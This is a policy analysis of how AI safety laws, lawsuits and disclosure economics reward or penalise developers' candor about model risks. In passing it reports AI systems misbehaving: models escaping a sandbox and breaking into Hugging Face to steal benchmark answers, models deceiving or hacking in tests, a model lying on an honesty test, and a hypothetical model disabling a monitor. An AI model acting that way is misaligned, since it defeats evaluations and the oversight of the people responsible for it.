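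OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. In the system card, it acknowledges that the framework's wording is "ambiguous" and could give the impression that any High cyber rating requires these safeguards when a company uses a model internally. OpenAI says it meant to require them only when a model has both high cyber skill and *long-range autonomy*, the ability to work independently over long periods. It concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown that ability and promised to clarify the wording.

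Several outsiders rejected this reading. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode wrote that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him, and the Midas Project said OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before releasing the model.

The meaning of that requirement matters because OpenAI was frank about its safeguards. It was monitoring the model's internal use only after the fact, and it conceded in the system card that this would not be adequate for the report on internal safeguards that its framework provides for. If the framework required those safeguards for every model with a High cyber rating, OpenAI seems to have fallen short by its own account.

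On OpenAI's reading, the answer depends on how autonomous the model was, but the company admits that it has no robust test of autonomy and used substitutes. The system card contains evidence for both sides. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios in one test by the security company Irregular. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw it still making progress on hard cyber tasks after tens of hours, and OpenAI itself says its cyber tests suggest "improved long-horizon autonomy".

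It is also unclear which document SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow. The accusation depends on it being the Preparedness Framework. Nolan's February report calls the framework's commitments legally binding, while Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…*, calls the same framework voluntary and not a legal requirement. If OpenAI relies on the framework to comply with SB 53, the February description is right, because the statute requires a developer to follow the framework it publishes.

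No enforcement action seems to have followed. The attorney general's office told Nolan in February that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

#### What OpenAI's openness did to it

Critics based their case almost entirely on OpenAI's own statements. The company had rated the model High as a precaution, described the limits of its monitoring, and admitted that it couldn't measure autonomy well. If it had waited for definitive evidence before using the High rating, the disputed requirement would not have been at issue. The Midas Project would have had very little basis for a complaint against a rival with an identical model and a vaguer framework.

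So far this penalty for candor has been modest, consisting of bad publicity and some legal risk. It isn't obviously unfair. If OpenAI promised a safeguard and left it out, the attorney general should be able to act, since otherwise SB 53's duty to comply would have no force. But it would be unfair to act against OpenAI and not against a rival that made vaguer promises.

The dispute returned in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that two models, the new GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, had escaped a locked-down test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Under its framework, if a model reaches the "Critical" level, OpenAI will halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Calvin and the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Nolan that the models seemed to meet the definition of "Critical".

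Johnston also saw a possible defense for OpenAI. One route to the Critical level requires a model to find unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws used against Hugging Face might not have been severe enough. OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about the rating, but said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish a technical report. The defense it used in February would be harder to use for these models, which reportedly worked on their own for days, though that doesn't show how autonomous GPT-5.3-Codex was.

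### How frameworks changed as the laws arrived

Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy that law and other regulations, and announced that its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. Gallagher describes the new framework as much thinner, with levels of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. Anthropic's most detailed commitments therefore stayed in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company doesn't regard as legally binding.

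In a footnote to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic says that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and deals with SB 53's definition elsewhere. A court might not accept this separation. SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and a prosecutor could argue that the Responsible Scaling Policy fits that definition, whatever the company calls it.

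On February 24, 2026, Anthropic released the third version of its policy, which dropped the core commitment to pause development if it couldn't meet its own safety standards. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- The danger levels had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high either.
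- The political climate had turned against regulation, and governments had not acted as the company had hoped.
- Some of the safeguards it would need for more capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve alone.

Anthropic added that it could have made compliance easy by defining the higher safety levels loosely, but that this would have undermined the policy's intent. It chose to say openly that it couldn't keep the old commitment, and promised instead to publish safety goals and regular reports on the overall risk from its models, with outside review in some cases.

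#### Promises that depend on rivals

The current version ties Anthropic's strongest commitments to what other companies do. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is ahead of everyone in building a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment lasts only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its rivals at that level have contained the risk, it will do at least as well, delaying if necessary. If some rivals are close behind and careless, neither commitment applies, though Anthropic says it would still strongly consider a pause.

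Anthropic's reason is that one careful company can't make the world safe by stopping. If it paused and others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. This is a serious argument, but it is also convenient for a company that wants to keep selling. OpenAI had added a similar clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The clause lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would announce the adjustment publicly.

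Clauses like these would be hard to enforce even in a binding framework. To show that Anthropic had breached its clause, the attorney general would have to prove what Anthropic believed about its competitors' unreleased models.

#### Was the law the reason?

SB 53 led to the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic says it wrote to comply with the law. The law is a much weaker explanation for the changes to the voluntary policy. Anthropic had already moved its legal obligations into another document, so by its own account it didn't face fines for breaking the old pause commitment. OpenAI's clause about rivals came five months before the governor signed SB 53. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, also points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had warned in earlier versions that it might revise key commitments if other developers weren't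 making similar ones.

Nothing public shows that Anthropic worried a court would treat both documents as binding. It might have worried about this without saying so, since a company that weakened a promise on its lawyers' advice would be unlikely to announce it.

Karnofsky describes another pressure that doesn't depend on a law. According to Gallagher, he wrote that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting them could have forced a ruinous slowdown. He doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result. His account suggests that a firm's own voluntary rules can discourage candor, and a legal penalty would add to that pressure.

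Reactions to the third version were mixed. GovAI, a research organization, thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow, but worried that others would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its word.

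### Should firms write the rules they have to follow?

Critics of these laws object that each firm writes the rules it is judged by. Gallagher argues that self-written rules will converge on the weakest ones, and contrasts this system with accounting, where an independent board writes the standards for public companies. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) adds that California has no systematic way to check whether firms keep their promises, so the attorney general has to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and suspicion.

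The Illinois audit addresses the second complaint better than the first. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) says auditors will check whether companies follow their own standards, which leaves the same gap as the FRONTIER Act's audits of large developers. An auditor would catch Larkfield's missing filter and find nothing wrong at Morrow, so the audit could further disadvantage Larkfield for being precise without making Morrow any safer. Illinois could reduce this problem if its auditors also reported when a framework was too vague to meet the law's requirements, and Wilson Sonsini's description of the audit seems to allow that.

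The first argument for letting firms write their own frameworks is that no one knows much about which standards are best. Gallagher cites Dean Ball, a policy analyst who considers SB 53's lack of prescription arguably a strength, because the technology changes too fast for legislators to define the best standards. Anthropic's experience partly supports him. In October 2024, a year before SB 53, the company replaced its preselected tests with a broader duty to argue that a model was far enough from danger, because its most accurate tests kept changing. A statute that had fixed those tests would soon have required the wrong ones. Firms may therefore leave some parts of a framework vague because they are honestly uncertain, without meaning to evade commitments.

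Defenders can also say that SB 53 limits vagueness in two ways. It requires every framework to cover certain topics, so a firm with no plan for stolen models or dangerous internal use has to reveal that under the relevant heading. It also requires firms to post their frameworks on a public website, where anyone can compare Larkfield's promise of a filter with Morrow's promise to consider something. A hospital choosing between them might prefer Larkfield. Anthropic believes public frameworks have already led other developers to adopt similar policies, and some to build comparable filters against biological weapons.

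Public comparison works, but so far mostly against firms that made specific promises, as The Midas Project's other cases show. xAI said in its framework that it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test, and argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Google had promised new evaluations whenever an update brought a "material increase in performance". In February 2026 it released a version of its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%, and at first said the older model's evaluations covered it. Google later said it had conducted additional safety evaluations.

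In both cases, critics could point to a number or condition that the company itself had chosen. Vague documents can draw criticism too, and Gallagher criticizes Anthropic's compliance framework for being thin. But calling a framework thin is a weaker accusation than saying a company broke its promise, and only a broken promise clearly exposes a firm to a fine under SB 53.

Minimum content rules would do more if they covered the form of a promise as well as its subject. A regulator could let the developer choose the danger level but require it to state one, name the test that measures it, and say what happens when a model reaches it. Morrow would then have to make a promise specific enough to break. *Trust but Verify* lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices that California still has to make. New York's financial regulator may decide this first, because it has the power to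 write rules before any large developer's duties begin.

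## Where does the law punish silence or reassurance instead?

Larkfield's precise promise about its filter exposed it to a fine that Morrow avoided by promising almost nothing. Other rules make it risky to say too little or to sound too confident. California bans false statements about catastrophic risk, courts expect manufacturers to warn customers of dangers, and a company selling shares can protect itself by telling investors in detail what might go wrong. These rules work best against a firm that knows about a danger and hides it. They do much less about a firm that never looked for dangers, and some of them discourage it from looking.

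### False statements about catastrophic risk

SB 53 bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. According to the text in AGORA, it also bars large developers from misleading anyone about whether they follow their own frameworks. The exception covers only statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances.

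Suppose Morrow tests its model once on each hazardous task, gets a score of 35%, and announces that the model poses no serious cyberattack risk. Morrow's sincere belief in this claim would probably have protected it from a perjury charge under the early drafts of SB 1047. Under SB 53, the attorney general could accept that Morrow was sincere and still argue that its conclusion was unreasonable given such a weak test. The argument would be stronger if Larkfield had already published how much extra attempts raise the score. The ban covers false reassurance but not silence, so Morrow can avoid the problem by making no claim about cyberattacks.

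The ban is also narrow. "Catastrophic risk" has the same casualty and damage thresholds as in the FRONTIER Act, and the incident must involve weapons assistance, an unsupervised attack or crime, or a model evading control. The ban therefore doesn't cover a false claim that a chatbot is safe for teenagers. The civil penalty covers only large developers, so a start-up with little revenue would break the law by lying but wouldn't face that penalty.

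A developer that knowingly overstated its model's dangers to impress customers would also violate the ban, because that would be a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. Anthropic's critics would have trouble proving it did this with Mythos Preview, given the model's British test results.

#### Does the ban make firms say less?

One commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* feared that the ban would keep companies quiet about catastrophe, and thought the pressure would be worst for views that went against prevailing opinion, as happened with COVID-19. Another commenter pointed to the good-faith exception and guessed that bad faith would be hard to prove in court.

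The guide's author replied that large developers have to publish risk assessments anyway. The objector then argued more narrowly that companies still have an incentive to keep quiet in podcasts and blog posts, which the required reports don't cover, even if the law as a whole leads them to disclose more. The author agreed that this incentive exists, but said the ban does more good than harm if the required reports are detailed enough, which would depend on how the state implements the law.

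That condition is doubtful. A large developer has to summarize the assessments it did under its own framework, so a vague framework can produce a short and uninformative summary. Developers below the revenue limit don't have to publish risk assessments. Their reports cover things like the release date, supported languages and intended uses. The author's reply therefore doesn't apply to them, though they also have less to fear from the ban.

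The objector is probably right about informal statements, since an executive who speculates on a podcast about a model's dangers gains little legally and might say something wrong. But a company that has to publish its test results gains much less by avoiding the subject elsewhere.

### Mandatory incident reports

SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a *critical safety incident* to California's Office of Emergency Services. This means one of four things:

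- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, and not in a test designed to provoke such behavior

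Only the deception provision covers near misses. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, late amendments limited the provisions on model weights and loss of control to cases where somebody is hurt. A developer whose most capable model was stolen might therefore have nothing to report until someone used it to cause harm. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, apparently nobody was injured, so SB 53 would have required a report only if their escape involved deceiving OpenAI in the way the statute describes.

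The European definition is broader. A "serious incident" under the AI Act includes serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. Providers of models with systemic risk report to the AI Office, and providers of high-risk systems report to national authorities.

| Rule | Usual deadline | Shorter deadlines |
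|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days after discovery | 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 72 hours | 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| EU code of practice, models with systemic risk | 15 days | 10 days for a death, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 2 for disrupted critical infrastructure |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 15 days | 10 days for a death, 2 for disrupted critical infrastructure |

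*New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026), an article by three lawyers at Cooley, is the source for the New York deadlines. The federal government has also started to demand reports. In October, after an incident involving Anthropic and government systems, President Trump's new Super Intelligence Force announced an industrywide mandate to report and fix incidents immediately, Curi (2026) writes in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*.

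All of these rules make it illegal for a developer to hide an incident, but only if the developer knows about it. If Larkfield monitors how its staff use its models and catches a model disabling a monitor, it has 15 days to tell California. If Morrow has the same incident but doesn't monitor this use, its 15 days never start. SB 53 counters this slightly by making large developers describe how they identify incidents. The AI Act does more for high-risk systems by requiring organizations that use them to tell the provider about any serious incident they find, so Morrow would learn of those incidents from its customers.

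Reporting an incident to California brings a firm little publicity. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and from January 2027 the state will publish only anonymized totals. But the attorney general or the emergency office can pass individual reports to the federal government. A developer that remembers the June 2026 letter to Anthropic might consider that possibility before deciding that a borderline event counts as an incident.

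### Employees who report dangers

SB 53 also protects some employees who report problems their company hasn't disclosed. A developer can't punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain managers that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe this.

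An employee who sues over retaliation must show that their report contributed to the company's decision to, for example, fire them. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same anyway, a higher standard than usual in civil cases. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the employee monthly, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter.

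These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, though California's general whistleblower law still protects other staff. They don't cover telling a journalist. But they do make silence riskier for a firm. If Larkfield's testers find that its model completes 60% of the hazardous tasks and the managers bury the result, any of those testers can report it to the attorney general. Morrow's testers have no such result to report, although they could complain that the firm had broken SB 53 in some other way.

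### The duty to warn customers

Product liability law deals with deliberate ignorance better than the other rules here. In California, a manufacturer generally must warn of risks that were known or *knowable* from the best scientific knowledge available when it sold the product. In *Borel v. Fibreboard*, an influential 1973 asbestos case, a federal appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field and said they had a duty to test their products.

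Under this standard, Larkfield's openness can increase Morrow's duties. Suppose Larkfield publishes a study showing that its model reinforces delusions in long conversations with vulnerable users. Morrow has an identical model and has never studied the subject. After the study appears, an injured Morrow customer can argue that any expert would have known of the danger, so Morrow should have warned about it too. Most other rules in this area give Morrow an advantage when Larkfield publishes something alarming, but under this standard Morrow loses an advantage.

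Larkfield also has to warn the people at risk, and an eighty-page report for specialists probably doesn't warn a lonely 15-year-old. Even a clear warning doesn't excuse a design that could easily have been safer.

Courts haven't settled how far these rules apply to chatbots, because product liability developed around physical goods. In a preliminary ruling in May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product-liability claims proceed against Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, over the suicide of a 14-year-old user.

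### Eight states sue OpenAI

Consumer-protection law prohibits deceptive claims about products. A state attorney general usually has to show that a claim or omission was likely to mislead ordinary customers about something that mattered to them, but generally does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

On October 14, 2026, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they argue that the company designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and that it then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan violent attacks. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, accused the company of "lying to Iowans" by calling the product safe. OpenAI replied that it has protections for younger users that many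 rival products lack, and that no system can be perfect.

OpenAI's reassurances matter because they bear on whether it misled people, which is a separate question from whether ChatGPT hurt them. If OpenAI had prominently warned about delusions in its ads, the states would have a weaker deception claim even if ChatGPT had behaved the same way. Morrow's product page doesn't mention safety, so a state suing Morrow would have to rely more on what the page left out. States can also challenge a practice as unfair, which depends mainly on the harm it causes. But a false claim in an ad is much easier to prove, so in practice these laws punish reassurance more reliably than silence.

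OpenAI's lawyers could cite its published estimate of how many users are in crisis as evidence that it didn't hide the problem. The states could answer that the estimate shows OpenAI knew about the problem while calling ChatGPT safe.

The states have good reason to think this approach can work. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* credits it with winning $942 million from Meta. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, notes that the suits followed Meta's $18 billion settlement over children's safety. The two figures probably refer to different cases.

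### Warnings to investors

In October 2026, Anthropic published its S-1, the document that an American company files before it first sells shares to the public. The filing devotes 90 pages to risk (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). In it, Anthropic tells investors that its own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). The risk section is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, according to a chart in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026).

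Securities law gives companies a strong reason to name their own risks. If an S-1 contains a material falsehood or omits a material fact it should have included, investors can sue the company even if the mistake was honest. Under the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, a court can dismiss a claim about an optimistic forecast if the document warned investors of the specific danger that occurred. A generic warning that "our business involves risk" gives little protection. Congress created a similar safe harbor in 1995, but it excludes initial public offerings, so Anthropic has to rely on the courts' version for its S-1.

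Anthropic's warning that it would probably remain the subject of disproportionate government scrutiny came true almost immediately. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demanded testimony from its executives on the day the company began pitching investors, according to Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. If the investigation lowers the share price, investors will find it hard to claim that they weren't warned.

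A long risk section can still understate the risks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary business problem, and downplays the danger "quite a lot". Securities law does little to correct this, since it protects people who lose money on shares. It gives Anthropic good reason to describe a lawsuit or a ban on its products in detail, but much less reason to be precise about human extinction, because no shareholders would be left to sue.

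Companies can also be sued for warning that something could happen when it already has. In 2023, a federal appeals court let investors sue Facebook for describing the misuse of user data as a possibility when the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had already misused it. The Supreme Court left that ruling in place the next year. An AI company would take a similar risk if it told investors only that a model might break out of a test environment when one already had.

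### When research becomes evidence

Many of these claims are easier to prove when a company knew of the danger, and the best proof is often its own research. In the standard example, an internal Meta slide that leaked in 2021 read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Two years later, 42 attorneys general sued Meta, arguing that it had reassured the public while its own studies showed harm.

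More research came out through the courts. In a 2020 project, Meta and the survey company Nielsen found that people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta stopped the project and says it did so because the method was flawed. School districts suing Meta described the findings in a filing that became public in November 2025. The filing also included a message from an employee who compared keeping quiet about the findings to the conduct of tobacco companies.

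Involving lawyers didn't reliably protect Meta either. In October 2025 a judge in Washington, D.C., ruled that the company couldn't use attorney-client privilege to withhold documents in which its lawyers appeared to have advised researchers to block or remove findings to limit its liability.

Meta's research hurt its legal position most when combined with its reassurances. If the company had published the 2020 results and warned users, the states would have had a weaker case that it deceived anyone, although injured users could still have cited the study to show what it knew. If a rival had an equally harmful product but no research department, both the states and injured users would have had less evidence against it. Under the law, a company can therefore avoid Meta's position by publishing what it finds or, at lower cost, by not doing the research.

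Mandatory reports create the same kind of evidence. In October 2023 a robotaxi made by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, struck a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. The company publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact. Pao and colleagues explain that a court compared this account with what Cruise had to report to regulators and, in March 2025, let key parts of an investors' fraud suit proceed. They expect plaintiffs to use AI incident reports in the same way. They also cite a new Connecticut law under which directors of large AI developers receive quarterly summaries of employees' reports about catastrophic risk. After an accident, investors could use those summaries to argue that the company knew its public statements were false. Investors could use SB 53's quarterly reports to directors for the same purpose.

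In the Cruise case, the court rightly allowed claims over a misleading reassurance, but its ruling also rewarded vagueness. Cruise executives had called the cars both "fully driverless" and "Level 4", and the court allowed claims only over "Level 4", because it could test that term against a technical definition. Pao and colleagues accordingly advise companies to use "plain, nontechnical language" in public, and observe that courts often treat general statements about safety as harmless puffery. A company that followed this advice would be harder to sue but would tell the public less.

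### Did the firms' own reports prompt the FTC's investigation?

The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. On October 14, 2026, it sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands, each more than 50 pages long, for documents on safety incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing. The request for marketing materials suggests the agency wants to compare what the companies told customers with what they knew.

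The best-known incident disclosure, OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in, can't have started the FTC's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reports that the investigation was under way before OpenAI published that account in July. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) also dates its start to before the break-in. None of the public reports explains what did start the investigation, so an earlier disclosure remains a possible cause.

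Later disclosures may well have shaped the demands. Curi links the demands to incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests, and says the administration grew more aggressive as disclosures continued. But the companies didn't volunteer all of the information. Axios had reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of potential incidents, some of them previously undisclosed. Two days later, Florida's attorney general cited that report when asking a court for an injunction against OpenAI.

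By late October, the FTC had confirmed document demands only to Anthropic and OpenAI, but it said that more would follow and that people at other AI companies had received demands to testify. If a firm that has disclosed no incidents gets the same 50-page demand, candor probably didn't determine whom the FTC investigated. The inclusion of the evaluator METR is more worrying. An evaluator's main product is frank findings about other companies' models, and developers may share less with one that has to hand its files to the government.

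FTC chair Andrew Ferguson has also accused AI companies of trying to panic Americans into supporting rules that would keep out smaller competitors. A company dealing with him therefore has to worry about sounding too alarmed as well as too reassuring.

### Executives accused of collusion

A public warning can also create legal trouble under antitrust law. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to slow down together for the sake of safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed that day. Six days later, four paying chatbot subscribers sued the companies, claiming that the exchange was an illegal agreement among competitors that would reduce the value of their subscriptions.

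Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which senior AI employees described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The employees meant this as a reason for governments to help, but the plaintiffs treat it as an early sign of coordination.

The suit faces a serious obstacle, because American antitrust law requires an agreement, and courts don't usually infer one just because rivals do or say similar things. It would also be unusual for companies to conspire through public statements. But Amodei proposed joint action and his competitors said yes, which is closer to an agreement than four executives independently calling AI dangerous would have been. Altman may have weakened the companies' position by writing that they didn't need to wait for an antitrust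 exemption before starting work.

Larkfield could warn the public, slow its own work, or ask Congress for regulation or an exemption without facing this kind of claim, because the plaintiffs don't object to any of these. It would risk one only by inviting Morrow to slow down too. A company would want to do that if it believed, as Anthropic does, that stopping alone wouldn't make the world safe. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety conversations. Senator Josh Hawley has said there is "no world" in which he would agree to exempt companies this powerful, so the companies' lawyers will probably tell executives to address such proposals to Congress and not to each other.

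## Do firms say less, or test less, when naming a risk brings duties?

Some rules punish companies for disclosing risks and others for staying silent about them, so the law alone doesn't determine how much a company will say. That also depends on what customers, investors and officials conclude when a company says nothing. Economists have studied this since the early 1980s, and their results help explain why a law can make firms test less as well as publish less. The theory is much better developed than the evidence on AI firms.

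### Why hiding bad news might not pay

Two papers from 1981 argue that a seller gains nothing by hiding bad news, because buyers assume the worst about anything left out. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a merchant who sells apples in closed boxes. If a box has no label, buyers conclude that it is empty, because a merchant with three apples inside would have written "at least three". They take "at least six" to mean exactly six, because a merchant with seven could have promised seven and charged more. The merchant therefore does best by putting the true number on every box.

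The same reasoning applies to risk. Suppose four firms sell AI assistants that differ only in how much harm a customer can expect each year: $0, $10, $20 or $30. Customers pay a dollar less for every dollar of harm they expect. If no firm publishes its figure, customers expect the average, $15, so the safest firm can raise its price by $15 by publishing. Customers then expect $20 from the three silent firms, so the $10 firm publishes too, and after that the $20 firm. Customers can then infer that the last firm's figure is $30, even if it stays silent. Economists call this process *unraveling*.

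It depends on strong assumptions. The seller must know how good its product is, buyers must know that the seller knows this, and publishing must cost nothing. Sellers must be unable to lie, because anyone can check their statements afterwards for free, and buyers must reason correctly about whatever sellers omit.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman who can leave out any of his data about a product but can't falsify it. Milgrom admits that the model takes verification to an extreme, since the buyer can even check the statement "I have reported everything I know". In a second version, the buyer can absorb only a few pieces of data, and the salesman reports the most favorable ones. If Morrow had 30 test results and room for three on its product page, it would print the best three. Customers would guess that the other 27 were no better than the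 worst of the three, but they wouldn't learn the actual results.

Both papers also assume that a bad product harms its buyer. That fits a chatbot that harms its own users, but not a model that is good at breaking into computers, because the victims are mostly strangers and some customers would pay extra for the skill. Those customers have no reason to treat Morrow's silence about hacking as bad news, and Larkfield's report may attract them.

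### Why firms stay silent anyway

The accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that unraveling stops early if publishing is costly. In his model, a manager knows something about the firm's value, wants the market to value the firm highly, and can either tell the truth or say nothing. Investors know that silence tends to mean worse news, but some managers still stay silent.

Suppose publishing costs each of the four firms $12 per customer, perhaps because rivals learn something useful. If all four start out silent, the safest firm still publishes, because it gains $15. Customers then expect $20 of harm from each of the other three. The $10 firm would gain only $10 by publishing, so it stays silent, and so do the two riskier firms. Customers are right about the silent firms on average, but they can't tell the $10 firm from the $30 one.

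Legal duties differ from Verrecchia's cost if they fall only on firms that admit a danger. Suppose a firm owes duties only if it reports harm of $20 or more. The two safer firms can then publish without taking on duties, and customers will realize that both silent firms are risky. A regulator can make the same inference but usually can't act on it. An agency needs evidence of what the model can do to apply a capability threshold, and a missing report is poor evidence. A silent firm may therefore lose some sales but still avoid the duties.

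Staying silent is safer for a firm when outsiders doubt that it knows anything. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, offered two theories of why managers withhold information even when releasing it wouldn't affect the firm's future earnings. One is that investors can't tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no news.

Suppose customers believe that half of all firms have never tested their assistants. An untested firm's expected harm is the average, $15. If the tested firms at $20 and $30 also keep quiet, they make up a third of the silent group, and customers expect this much harm from a silent firm:

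(2/3 × $15) + (1/3 × $25) ≈ $18

Saying nothing makes the $20 firm look slightly better and the $30 firm look much better, because both can be mistaken for firms that really don't know.

Dye's explanation seems to fit AI developers best. Nobody outside Morrow knows how many attempts it allowed at each hazardous task, or whether it ran the tasks at all. Missing audits under New York's hiring-tool law were just as hard to interpret.

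### How compulsory disclosure can discourage testing

Requiring firms to publish what they know can backfire, as Polinsky and Shavell (2010) show in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*. In their model, no firm knows at first how harmful its product is, but each can pay to find out, and this costs some firms less than others. The government can tell whether a firm has the information but can't make the firm acquire it.

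The four harm levels illustrate the result. If disclosure is voluntary, a firm that doesn't test looks like an $18 firm. A firm that tests has an equal chance of each result. It publishes $0 or $10 and hides $20 or $30, so on average customers will expect this much harm from it:

($0 + $10 + $18 + $18) / 4 ≈ $12

Testing is therefore worth roughly $7 per customer. If disclosure is compulsory, customers know that a silent firm hasn't tested, and they expect $15 of harm from it. A firm that tests has to publish whatever it finds, and the average of the four possible results is also $15, so it gains nothing by testing.

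In Polinsky and Shavell's full model, a firm still gains something by testing under compulsory disclosure, because it can set a better price once it knows the risk. But it always gains less than under voluntary disclosure, so fewer firms test. Customers may be better or worse off, because they learn the bad news that firms would have hidden but miss some good news that firms would have discovered and published. Even without any further penalty, firms probably test too little, because customers keep part of the benefit. When demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, a firm under compulsory disclosure captures exactly half of the social value of the information.

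The effect of compulsory disclosure also depends on the type of liability. Under *strict liability*, a firm pays for any harm its product causes, however careful it was. Fully compensated customers don't need to worry about risk, so compulsory and voluntary disclosure rules have the same effect, and a firm that knows its risk builds the cost into its price. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it was careless. Firms in the model take enough care to avoid paying, and compulsory disclosure discourages testing just as it would with no liability.

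Two of the model's assumptions matter especially for AI law. The first is that every firm makes a different product. Polinsky and Shavell set aside the case where firms sell the same product, because one firm's disclosure would then affect the others. Larkfield and Morrow do sell the same product. If customers knew that the two firms' AI models were identical, they could learn about Morrow's from Larkfield's tests, and Morrow would have even less reason to pay for its own tests.

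The second is that regulators can't control testing. If they could control it perfectly, compulsory disclosure would no longer discourage testing. In practice, regulators control some of it. American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one, and mattress makers to expose a mattress to a flame for 30 minutes but no longer. A firm that suspects its brakes fail under a 200-pound rider can still choose not to check.

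### Larkfield's choice

These papers are mainly about what customers will pay. When a law's scope depends on what a firm says, the firm also has to weigh the legal duties its statements could bring.

Suppose Larkfield has found a danger in its model. Naming it would bring $20 million in extra duties, but also $5 million in business from customers who trust the firm more, for a net cost of $15 million. If Larkfield hides the danger and the government catches it, it pays a $50 million penalty. Let *p* be the chance of getting caught. Candor is cheaper if

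50*p* > 20 − 5, or *p* > 0.30

Larkfield will therefore name the danger only if it thinks the government has more than a 30% chance of catching it. If the penalty is $1 million, the most that SB 53 allows for a single violation, Larkfield won't name the danger even if it is certain to be caught. Penalties would exceed $15 million only if the state proved more than 15 separate violations.

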